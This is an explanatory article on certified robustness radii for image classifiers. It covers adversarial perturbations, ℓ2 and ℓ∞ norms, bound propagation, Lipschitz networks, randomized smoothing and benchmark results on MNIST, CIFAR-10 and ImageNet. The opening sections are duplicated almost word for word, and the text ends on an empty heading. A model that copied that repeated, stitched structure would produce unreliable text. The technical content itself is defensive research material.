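# What certified robustness radii mean for image classifiers

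## What a certified radius guarantees

A certified radius is a distance around an image within which a classifier's prediction provably cannot change. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". The proof covers every altered picture within the radius, including those nobody has tested.

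Researchers began to look for such proofs because accurate classifiers turned out to be fragile. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would give each one a chosen wrong class. For an image x, a classifier f and a target class l, they minimised the length of a change r such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel value in x + r stayed between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

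Changes found in this way are called adversarial perturbations, and they do far more damage than random noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel cut a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a network that seemed robust on an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack, run for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, did not change the prediction, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation of the permitted size that made the network classify the eight as a two.

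### Distance, robust radius and certificate

A pixel value is one colour channel of one pixel, scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is the difference, value by value, between an original image and a changed one. Two measures of its size dominate the field:

- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of pixel values.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change made to any single pixel value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

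Interpreting a certified radius requires knowing its norm. Changing one pixel value by 1 gives an ℓ2 norm and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Changing a hundred pixel values by 0.1 each also gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, but an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.1.

The robust radius of an image is the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as

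r* = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : F(x′) ≠ F(x) },

where F(x) is the predicted class and "inf" is the greatest lower bound of the distances in the set. Some authors measure from the true class instead. In the definition that Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use, an image that the classifier already gets wrong has a radius of zero.

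Nobody can compute r* exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, that the decision problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, which in practice means that computing time can increase very rapidly as the network grows. A certificate avoids this difficulty by proving only that the classifier gives the same prediction for every image in a stated region. The certified radius R is the size of that region and is always a lower bound on r*. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since it finds an image with a different prediction at a known distance.

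The two bounds can be far apart. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares them for a network that predicts a number instead of a class.

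## What a certified radius guarantees

A certified radius is a distance around an image within which a classifier's prediction is proven not to change. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". The proof covers every altered picture within that distance, including those nobody has tested.

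Researchers began to look for such proofs because accurate classifiers were found to be fragile. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would move a correctly classified image into a chosen wrong class. For an image x, a classifier f and a target class l, the search minimises the length of a change r such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel value in x + r stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the search found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original.

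These changes are called adversarial perturbations, and they do far more damage than random noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel cut a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that seemed robust on an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack, run for 200 steps with 10 random restarts, did not change the prediction, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation of the permitted size that changed it from "eight" to "two".

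### Distance, robust radius and certificate

A pixel value is one colour channel of one pixel, scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is the difference, value by value, between an original image and a changed one. Two measures of its size dominate the field:

- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of pixel values.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change made to any single pixel value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

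A certified radius cannot be interpreted without knowing which norm it uses. For example, changing one pixel value by 1 and changing a hundred pixel values by 0.1 each both give an ℓ2 norm of 1, but the ℓ∞ norm is 1 for the first change and 0.1 for the second.

The robust radius of an image is the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as

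r* = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : F(x′) ≠ F(x) },

where F(x) is the predicted class and "inf" is the greatest lower bound of the distances in the set. Some authors measure from the true class instead. Under the definition in Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, an image that the classifier already gets wrong has a radius of zero.

Computing r* exactly is infeasible for large networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, notes that complete verification of a common type of network is NP-complete, so the computing time can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. A certificate avoids this computation by proving only that the classifier gives the same prediction for every image in a stated region. The certified radius R is the size of that region and a lower bound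 on r*. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since it finds an image with a different prediction at a known distance.

The gap between the two bounds can be large. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares them for a model that predicts a number instead of a class. On 82 test samples, the radius at which an attack succeeded was on average 3.4 times the certified radius, and the paper describes factors of two or more as common among classifiers. The certificate may be too cautious, or the attack may have missed a closer image, and the ratio alone does not show which.

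A small certified radius is therefore weak evidence of fragility. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, has an exact formula for its robust radius, but that radius may be tiny.

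### Three ways to obtain a radius

Bound propagation follows a region of images through the network, layer by layer. In the interval version that Gowal and colleagues studied, every pixel value starts as an interval from x − ε to x + ε, and these intervals form an ℓ∞ region of radius ε. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b from inputs a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, each uncertain by 0.1, its output is centred on 0.7 and uncertain by 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.4 and 1.0. This continues until each class has an interval for its final score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction holds throughout the region. Repeating the test with different values of ε yields a radius. The intervals ignore the fact that inputs to a layer vary together, so they tend to grow too wide, although training can keep them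 narrow. They are looser for the ℓ2 norm. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that a box drawn around an n-dimensional ball reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does. Their method follows the shape of the region more closely, but they still describe tight ℓ2 verification at scale as an open challenge.

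Lipschitz networks limit how fast the class scores can change. If a network has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation of size r moves its vector of class scores by at most L·r. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2·L·r, which happens when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. Dividing the gap between the top two scores by √2·L gives a certified radius. With L = 1 and top scores of 3.0 and 2.3, the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but for an ordinary network the product is usually far too large to be useful. Designers instead build layers whose constant is 1 by construction, often from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large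 collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most frequent class. The radius increases with that class's share of the predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula that most later work uses in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for ℓ2 perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

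Standard bound propagation and Lipschitz networks give deterministic guarantees, meaning that the prediction cannot change inside the region if the calculation is right. A smoothing certificate holds with high probability, because it rests on a random sample of noisy copies. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines bound propagation with sampling, which gives tighter bounds but makes the guarantee probabilistic also.

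### Randomized smoothing step by step

Call the original network f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise η disturbs the image:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

The noise is independent for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues, in its simplest form, is that if p_A exceeds one half, g returns the same class for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

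R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. A class predicted for half the copies gets a radius of zero, one predicted for 84% gets about σ, and one predicted for 97.7% gets about 2σ.

The proof for two classes considers the worst case for a given perturbation δ. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud shifted by δ. We know only that f assigns class A to a share p_A of the original cloud. Among classifiers with that share, the one that does worst on the shifted cloud assigns class B to the points that are most common there relative to the original cloud. These are the points farthest along the direction of δ. A version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, shows that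 this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To leave a share p_A of the original cloud on the A side, the boundary must be at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

Moving the cloud by ‖δ‖₂ towards that boundary reduces the share of class A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

Under noise, the worst possible classifier's probability of returning the original class stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The real classifier does at least as well, so it also keeps its majority up to that distance.

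The argument also explains how heavy noise can protect against a much smaller perturbation. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 97, but almost all of it is orthogonal to δ. Along any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25, and the theorem depends on the size of δ relative to this standard deviation.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A alone cannot certify a radius larger than R, because beyond R the smoothed prediction of some base classifier with the same p_A would change. A particular network's robust radius can still be larger than R. They construct a one-dimensional example in which f returns class B on an interval around zero and class A everywhere else. With a suitably chosen interval, f assigns class A to only slightly more than half of the noisy copies at zero, and to a larger share at every other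 point. The smoothed prediction is therefore class A everywhere, but the certified radius at zero can be arbitrarily small.

### From a sample to a certificate

For a neural network nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the certification algorithm estimates it:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, 100 in the original experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify a fresh and much larger set, usually 100,000 copies, and count how many fall in the candidate class.
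3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count, by the Clopper–Pearson method for proportions. The true p_A lies below this bound with probability at most α, the failure probability.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses a fresh set because a class chosen for its high count in a sample tends to look stronger in that sample than it really is. The algorithm can abstain, meaning it issues no certificate, when the count is close or when the small first sample led to the wrong candidate.

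Suppose that σ is 0.25, α is 0.001, and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies fall in one class. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower confidence bound is about 0.98899. Φ⁻¹ of that bound is about 2.290, so

R = 0.25 × 2.290 ≈ 0.57.

Without the safety margin, the observed share would have given a radius of 0.58, so with this many copies the margin reduces the radius only slightly. With 990 out of 1,000 copies, the same share would give a radius of only about 0.49. A count of 60,000 out of 100,000 would give about 0.06, and the algorithm would abstain below roughly 50,500. Even a unanimous count gives a finite radius, because a sample cannot prove that p_A equals 1.

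The failure probability, α, applies to each run on each image. With α = 0.001, a test on 10,000 images could produce an average of up to ten invalid certificates, and nothing would distinguish them from the valid ones.

The full theorem gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up class. The algorithm's short formula is also conservative because it assumes that every copy outside class A belongs to a single rival, so that p_B = 1 − p_A. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the full formula can certify an image even when p_A is below one half. However, it needs valid bounds for many classes at once, and splitting α among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet makes each bound looser. They group the unlikely classes together to reduce the number of bounds.

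### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base network f may still change its answer on the clean image after a tiny perturbation, so anyone who deploys f without the noise has no certificate. A deployed system also only approximates g, using predictions on noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, but 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 noisy copies. Their fast prediction procedure abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 4% with 1,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than R, which may leave class A with a bare majority, so that g's answer is unchanged but the fast procedure mostly abstains. A system that needs an answer every time can therefore fail inside a valid radius.

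The theorem also does not establish that the prediction is correct, because the formula does not include the true class. Brau and colleagues make the same point about certificates in general, noting that a model that is confidently wrong stays wrong throughout the certified region. Benchmarks therefore check predictions against known labels, which a user with a new photograph does not have.

A certified radius also doesn't account for what the covered images look like to a person. The radius depends on σ and the count of noisy copies, and the region it covers is a ball that extends equally far in every direction. A faint grain over the whole picture and a short dark stroke that closes the gap in a handwritten digit can have the same ℓ2 norm, so the proof treats them alike even though a person would not.

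### Three questions about a radius

Whether a radius of 0.57 is meaningful depends on what its user wants to know. "Meaningful" can refer to three questions, and answering each one requires evidence from outside the proof.

The original worry about adversarial examples concerned changes people cannot see, and determining whether a certified radius covers them requires measurements of human vision. A perturbation's norm does not determine whether it is visible, because a perturbation with a small norm can be concentrated in a few pixels, and tiny changes to every pixel can add up to a large norm. A certificate could thus include many visible changes and still miss some invisible ones.

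The true label of an image is the class that people, usually a panel, assign to it. A larger certified radius is an improvement only if every image within it has the same true label. The classifier's prediction is constant inside the certified region, so if the region contains an image that people would put in a different class, the classifier must be wrong on that image or on the original. Szegedy and colleagues argued that imperceptibly tiny perturbations do not normally change an image's class. That assumption is reasonable for the perturbations they studied, but it may not hold at every radius that later methods can certify.

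For the same image, a certified ℓ2 radius may be too small to cover a barely visible change spread over the whole picture, yet large enough to cover a compact change that turns one digit into another. There may therefore be no single ℓ2 distance that separates barely visible changes from changes that alter the digit.

Whether a certified radius covers the changes that occur in practice has to be judged with evidence from the setting where the classifier is used. Cullen and colleagues observe that guarantees stated in the usual norms are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. Moving a picture sideways by a few pixels can change many pixel values while leaving the object intact. Deliberate attackers may also have no reason to stay within the radius. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search for a real product or service where an attacker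 would need an indistinguishable perturbation, which found no compelling case. Attackers often benefit from being inconspicuous, but if a subtle change fails, they can usually try a more obvious one or start from a different image. The search cannot rule out cases that have appeared since, but it does mean that anyone who offers a small ℓ2 radius as protection against attack has to explain why an attacker would stay within it.

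## How radii are measured on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers compare certified classifiers by their certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. Because a certified radius is a lower bound on the robust radius, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and robustly at radius r. Most comparisons use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. MNIST images have 784 pixel values each. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 per image, and ImageNet photographs have 150,528 at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels.

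### The test protocol

The usual protocol for randomized smoothing comes from Cohen and colleagues, who certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 images from ImageNet. They used 100 and then 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a failure probability of 0.001. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same settings, with its 500 ImageNet images chosen at random.

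Certifying a subset of 500 images saves computing time. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at the 2019 speed of 110 seconds per image would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, 500 images take about 15 hours.

Scores on a small subset are less precise. If a classifier scores 49% on 500 random images, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 53%. A lead of two or three points over another paper's ImageNet score may therefore come from the choice of images, unless both papers used the same ones.

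Lipschitz networks need only one pass per image and no noise, so sample counts and failure probabilities do not apply to them.

### Noise level and the accuracy curve

A smoothed classifier can certify an image to radius r only if the leading class wins a large enough share of the noisy copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the threshold as p = Φ(r/σ). For a radius of 0.5, the class needs 97.7% of the copies at a noise level of σ = 0.25 but only 84.1% at σ = 0.5. Heavier noise lowers the threshold, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. A low σ therefore gives better scores at small radii, while large radii need a high σ.

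For this reason, Cohen and colleagues trained several ImageNet classifiers and reported the best one at each radius. Their 2019 scores were 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. No single classifier achieved all four. The one that scored 49% used σ = 0.25 and had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, while the one that scored 12% used σ = 1.00 and had an ordinary accuracy of 44%. A user has to choose one σ in advance, and that choice affects accuracy at every radius.

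Lipschitz networks involve a similar choice during training. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, each with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. Their largest network for a radius of 36/255 labels 57.0% of unaltered images correctly, and the one for a radius of 1 labels 41.0% correctly.

A plot of certified accuracy against the radius r shows more than any single score. The curve starts at the share of images that the classifier labels correctly without abstaining, and it never rises as r grows. The area under the curve is the average certified radius (ACR), which a few very large radii can inflate.

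### The sampling ceiling

Smoothing curves fall gradually and then drop abruptly to zero. The drop comes from the number of noisy copies, not from the images.

Suppose that all n copies of an image fall in one class, the best result possible. If the true probability of that class were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The lower confidence bound is the value of p at which pⁿ equals the failure probability α, so the bound is α^(1/n) and the largest radius that the algorithm can return is

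R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and R_max is about 3.81σ. Even a constant classifier, which gives the same class for every image and so has an infinite robust radius, gets no more than this. Extra copies raise the ceiling slowly:

| Noisy copies (α = 0.001) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

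At the standard sample count, the curves for σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 cannot extend past radii of about 0.95, 1.91 and 3.81. If a curve is still high just before it drops to zero at this limit, many images may have much larger robust radii that would take more samples to certify.

The ceiling can also reveal errors in published tables. The main ImageNet table of Cohen and colleagues lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.50, but with that noise level and 100,000 copies, no image can have a certified radius above 1.91. Reaching 2.0 would take about 220,000 copies, all given the same label. The score probably belongs to the classifier with σ = 1.00.

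Using fewer copies lowers the whole curve as well as its end point. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* derives an approximate bound of z/√n on the average loss of certified accuracy, where n is the number of copies and z is the normal quantile for α, about 3.09 when α is 0.001. The average is over thresholds spread evenly between one half and one, and the result assumes a particular form for the distribution of class probabilities. The bound is about one percentage point for 100,000 copies and ten points for 1,000. A paper that uses 1,000 copies to save time can therefore report lower certified accuracy than one that uses 100,000 with the same network.

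### Customary radii

Smoothing papers and Lipschitz papers report different sets of radii:

| Dataset | Norm | Usual radii | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 0.25 to 2.25, in steps of 0.25 | Smoothing |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.58 | Lipschitz networks |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.25 to 2.25, in steps of 0.25 | Smoothing |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 | Lipschitz networks |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255 to 16/255, in steps of 2/255 | Smoothing |
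| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0.5 to 3.5, in steps of 0.5 | Smoothing |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 36/255 and 1 | Lipschitz networks |

The ImageNet radii for smoothing extend the set used in the 2019 study, which was 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The radii for Lipschitz networks are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, where 1/255 is one grey level. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) adds 255/255, or 1. Hu and colleagues chose 36/255 because it is common in work on Lipschitz networks, and 1 because it is common in work on smoothing. Such choices make papers comparable, but they don't show whether a person would notice a change of that size in an image.

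An ℓ2 radius from Gaussian smoothing can also be converted to an ℓ∞ radius by dividing it by the square root of the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 the divisor is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results that Hong and colleagues list for the 2019 method therefore cannot describe the same network, since they give 25% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 but only 14% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.50 and 9% at 1.75.

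### Smoothing scores since 2019

Much of the progress in smoothing has come from better classification of noisy copies. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, an image-generating network trained to remove noise cleans each copy, and an ordinary pretrained classifier then labels it. The theorem still holds because the two networks together count as one base classifier. With this method, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), compared with 49% in 2019.

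In diffusion-denoised smoothing, the denoiser can misjudge the amount of noise and pass unusual images to the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the most damaging of these cases, and reports the best certified accuracy and ACR so far for this type of smoothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports better results than the 2022 method at noise levels of 1.5 and 2.0. However, it compares accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy at radius zero, so its results don't show which method has higher certified accuracy at radii of 0.5 or 1.0.

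Earlier methods score higher on ImageNet than the one in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026), although the paper reports surpassing leading certified defences. Its method, which combines Lipschitz layers with random noise inside the network, scores at best 55.6% at radius 0.5, 41.1% at 1.0 and 24.8% at 2.0. A denoising method in the comparison table of Hong and colleagues already had 59%, 48% and 31% at those radii, and the 71% from 2022 is higher still.

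The baselines in that paper also have problems. Dhar and colleagues list the 2019 smoothing method at 48.7% for radius 0.25 and at zero for 0.5, but the original study reported 49% at 0.5. They appear to have halved the radii. For three other smoothing methods at σ = 0.25, they give CIFAR-10 scores between 5.7% and 16.2% at radius 1.5, which is six times σ. Under the standard formula, certifying an image at that radius would take about seven billion noisy copies, all classified the same way.

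The new network's certificates also depend on the doubtful assumption that a stack of blocks, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, has a constant of at most 2. The usual rule is to multiply the constants, which gives bounds of 4 for two blocks and 8 for three, and the certified radii would shrink in proportion.

### Lipschitz scores

Among Lipschitz networks, the networks of Hu and colleagues have the best results at most of the usual radii. Their CIFAR-10 comparison includes BRONet, a strong earlier design, and AOL, which favours larger radii (certified accuracy in per cent):

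| Network | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million, with generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

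Extra training images matter more here than the choice of network, so a fair comparison has to match the training data. Adding artificially generated images to the training set raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6 points at 36/255 and by almost 12 at 108/255. With these images, its lead over BRONet is less than one point at all three radii. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

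The same caution applies on ImageNet, where Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255 and 22.4% at radius 1 with LipNeXt, a network of two billion parameters. They describe the result at 36/255 as a gain of 3% over earlier work. That is roughly LipNeXt's lead over BRONet trained without generated images, which reaches 37.6%. With generated images, BRONet reaches 40.7%, half a point below LipNeXt. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet, so it may have room to improve.

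Smoothing still scores higher on ImageNet. At radius 1, smoothing's 37% from 2019 is well above LipNeXt's 22.4%. At radius 0.14, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.1% for smoothing with only 2,000 copies per image.

On CIFAR-10 the two methods are closer. The denoising method in Hong and colleagues' table certifies 76% of images at radius 0.25 and 66% at 0.5. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so smoothing certifies at least 66% at 0.42, where the best LipNeXt model certifies 55.8%. The published figures don't show which method is ahead at 0.14 and 0.28, and LipNeXt is more accurate on unaltered images.

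A deterministic certificate also depends on correct arithmetic. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for some of those images. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, poses a more general risk. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

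Rounding can also invalidate certificates, because proofs usually treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, constructed cases in which a formally verified certifier, itself using exact arithmetic, issued certificates that the rounded network violated. Someone who controls a network's weights can produce such false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole system, but Murray's result does not show that rounding has inflated LipNeXt's scores.

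### Unequal noise and "equivalent" radii

Some smoothing methods add more noise to some pixel values than to others, for example less at the centre of a picture, where the object usually is. If pixel value i has noise level σᵢ, the certificate covers every perturbation with

√(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified region is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise. An ordinary ℓ2 ball must fit inside the ellipsoid, so the smallest noise level determines the ball's radius: R = min(σᵢ) × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

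Hong and colleagues also report a second number, which uses the geometric mean of all the noise levels instead of the smallest one. This is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid. Suppose that Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2, and that half of the pixel values have a noise level of 0.1 and the other half 2.5. The geometric mean is 0.5, so the radius is 1.0. But a perturbation confined to one pixel value with a noise level of 0.1 has a guarantee only up to 0.2. Hong and colleagues state that this volume-based radius is an auxiliary measure and not a formal guarantee.

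The two measures can give different results for the same method. When Hong and colleagues learned one noise pattern for a whole dataset, accuracy by the volume measure increased greatly, with values as high as 6 on MNIST, but accuracy by the ordinary radius improved only modestly. Enlarging a region in directions that barely affect the classifier adds volume without protecting the pixels that affect it most.

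Their highest scores come from noise that a small network designs separately for each image. They report 65% on CIFAR-10 at an ordinary radius of 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in their table, and 50% on ImageNet at 2.0. These figures use the smallest noise level, so the "equivalent" radius does not explain them, but they have a different problem.

The noise network computes its settings from the clean image, and the proof keeps those settings fixed while the image changes. A deployed system would receive only the altered image and compute different settings from it, so the proof would not apply to its prediction. Hong and colleagues recognise this problem in earlier methods, some of which store the noise settings for later use. They argue that their certificate is sound because it concerns the clean image and fixes the noise settings computed from it. The theorem is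 valid for a classifier built around one known clean image, which a user under attack does not have.

The noise network also adds an offset to each pixel value, and Hong and colleagues observe that these offsets are large. Because the offset stays fixed during certification, it could carry information about the clean image's class into every altered copy. In the extreme case, the classifier could determine the class from the offset alone, and only the number of copies would limit its certified radius. The reported scores don't measure how much this happens, and they should not be ranked with scores from methods that use one noise level for all images.

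The MNIST baseline for the 2019 method also needs correcting, because its row repeats the method's CIFAR-10 figures exactly, from 83% at radius zero to 4% at 2.25. The strongest competing method on MNIST in the table has 99% and 40% at those radii.

### Surrogate and proxy certificates

Several papers from 2026 replace most of the sampling with a calculation that takes less compute, which changes what the certificate guarantees. Under the 2019 procedure, the failure probability of 0.001 applies to each image, however unusual, because only the random noise can cause a failure. The lower-compute methods of Park and Zargarbashi instead limit the failure rate across a population of images.

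Park and colleagues train a network to predict, from one pass over the image, the share of noisy copies that the classifier would assign to the leading class. They compare these predictions with sampled lower bounds on a separate set of images and choose a correction δ large enough to cover nearly all the overestimates. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), where q is the predicted share. The correction also limits the radius, which cannot exceed 2.33σ if δ is 0.01.

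Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of sampling in the experiments, and the saving made up for the preparation after roughly 100,000 images. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability for a new image drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images. It does not give that assurance for a particular image, or for one that an attacker has selected or altered, because the attacker's image is not a random draw.

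Zargarbashi and colleagues account for altered images in their calibration. Their proxy certificate is a quick test, such as whether the network's top score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that, on average, at most a fraction α of future inputs both pass the test and have a prediction that a perturbation has changed. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, with α = 0.05, 56.1% of images passed the proxy test, while full smoothing certified 70.1%. Both figures include incorrect predictions. The certification step needed one pass through the network instead of 1,950, though finding the prediction took another 50.

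The 5% limit applies to all inputs, not only to approved ones. If the test approves 56% of inputs, nearly 9% of its approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the guarantee does not hold separately for any class or subgroup, so the errors may also be concentrated in one class. They also tested a version that runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. It approved 72.4% of images, 2.3 points more than full smoothing, but the full certificate had declined to certify the additional images.

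In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate how noise would spread through the network, derive a probability distribution over the classes, and sample from that distribution instead of classifying noisy copies of the image. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices, and they report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

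The confidence bound in this method covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but it does not by itself cover the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. The approximation treats most of the network as linear around the image, which is accurate for small changes, but smoothing noise is large. Lin and colleagues give a theoretical argument that their certificates are valid. Drawing more samples raises the sampling ceiling but cannot reduce the approximation error, so a larger radius from this method need not reflect more evidence about the network.

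## How large a given radius is in pixel terms

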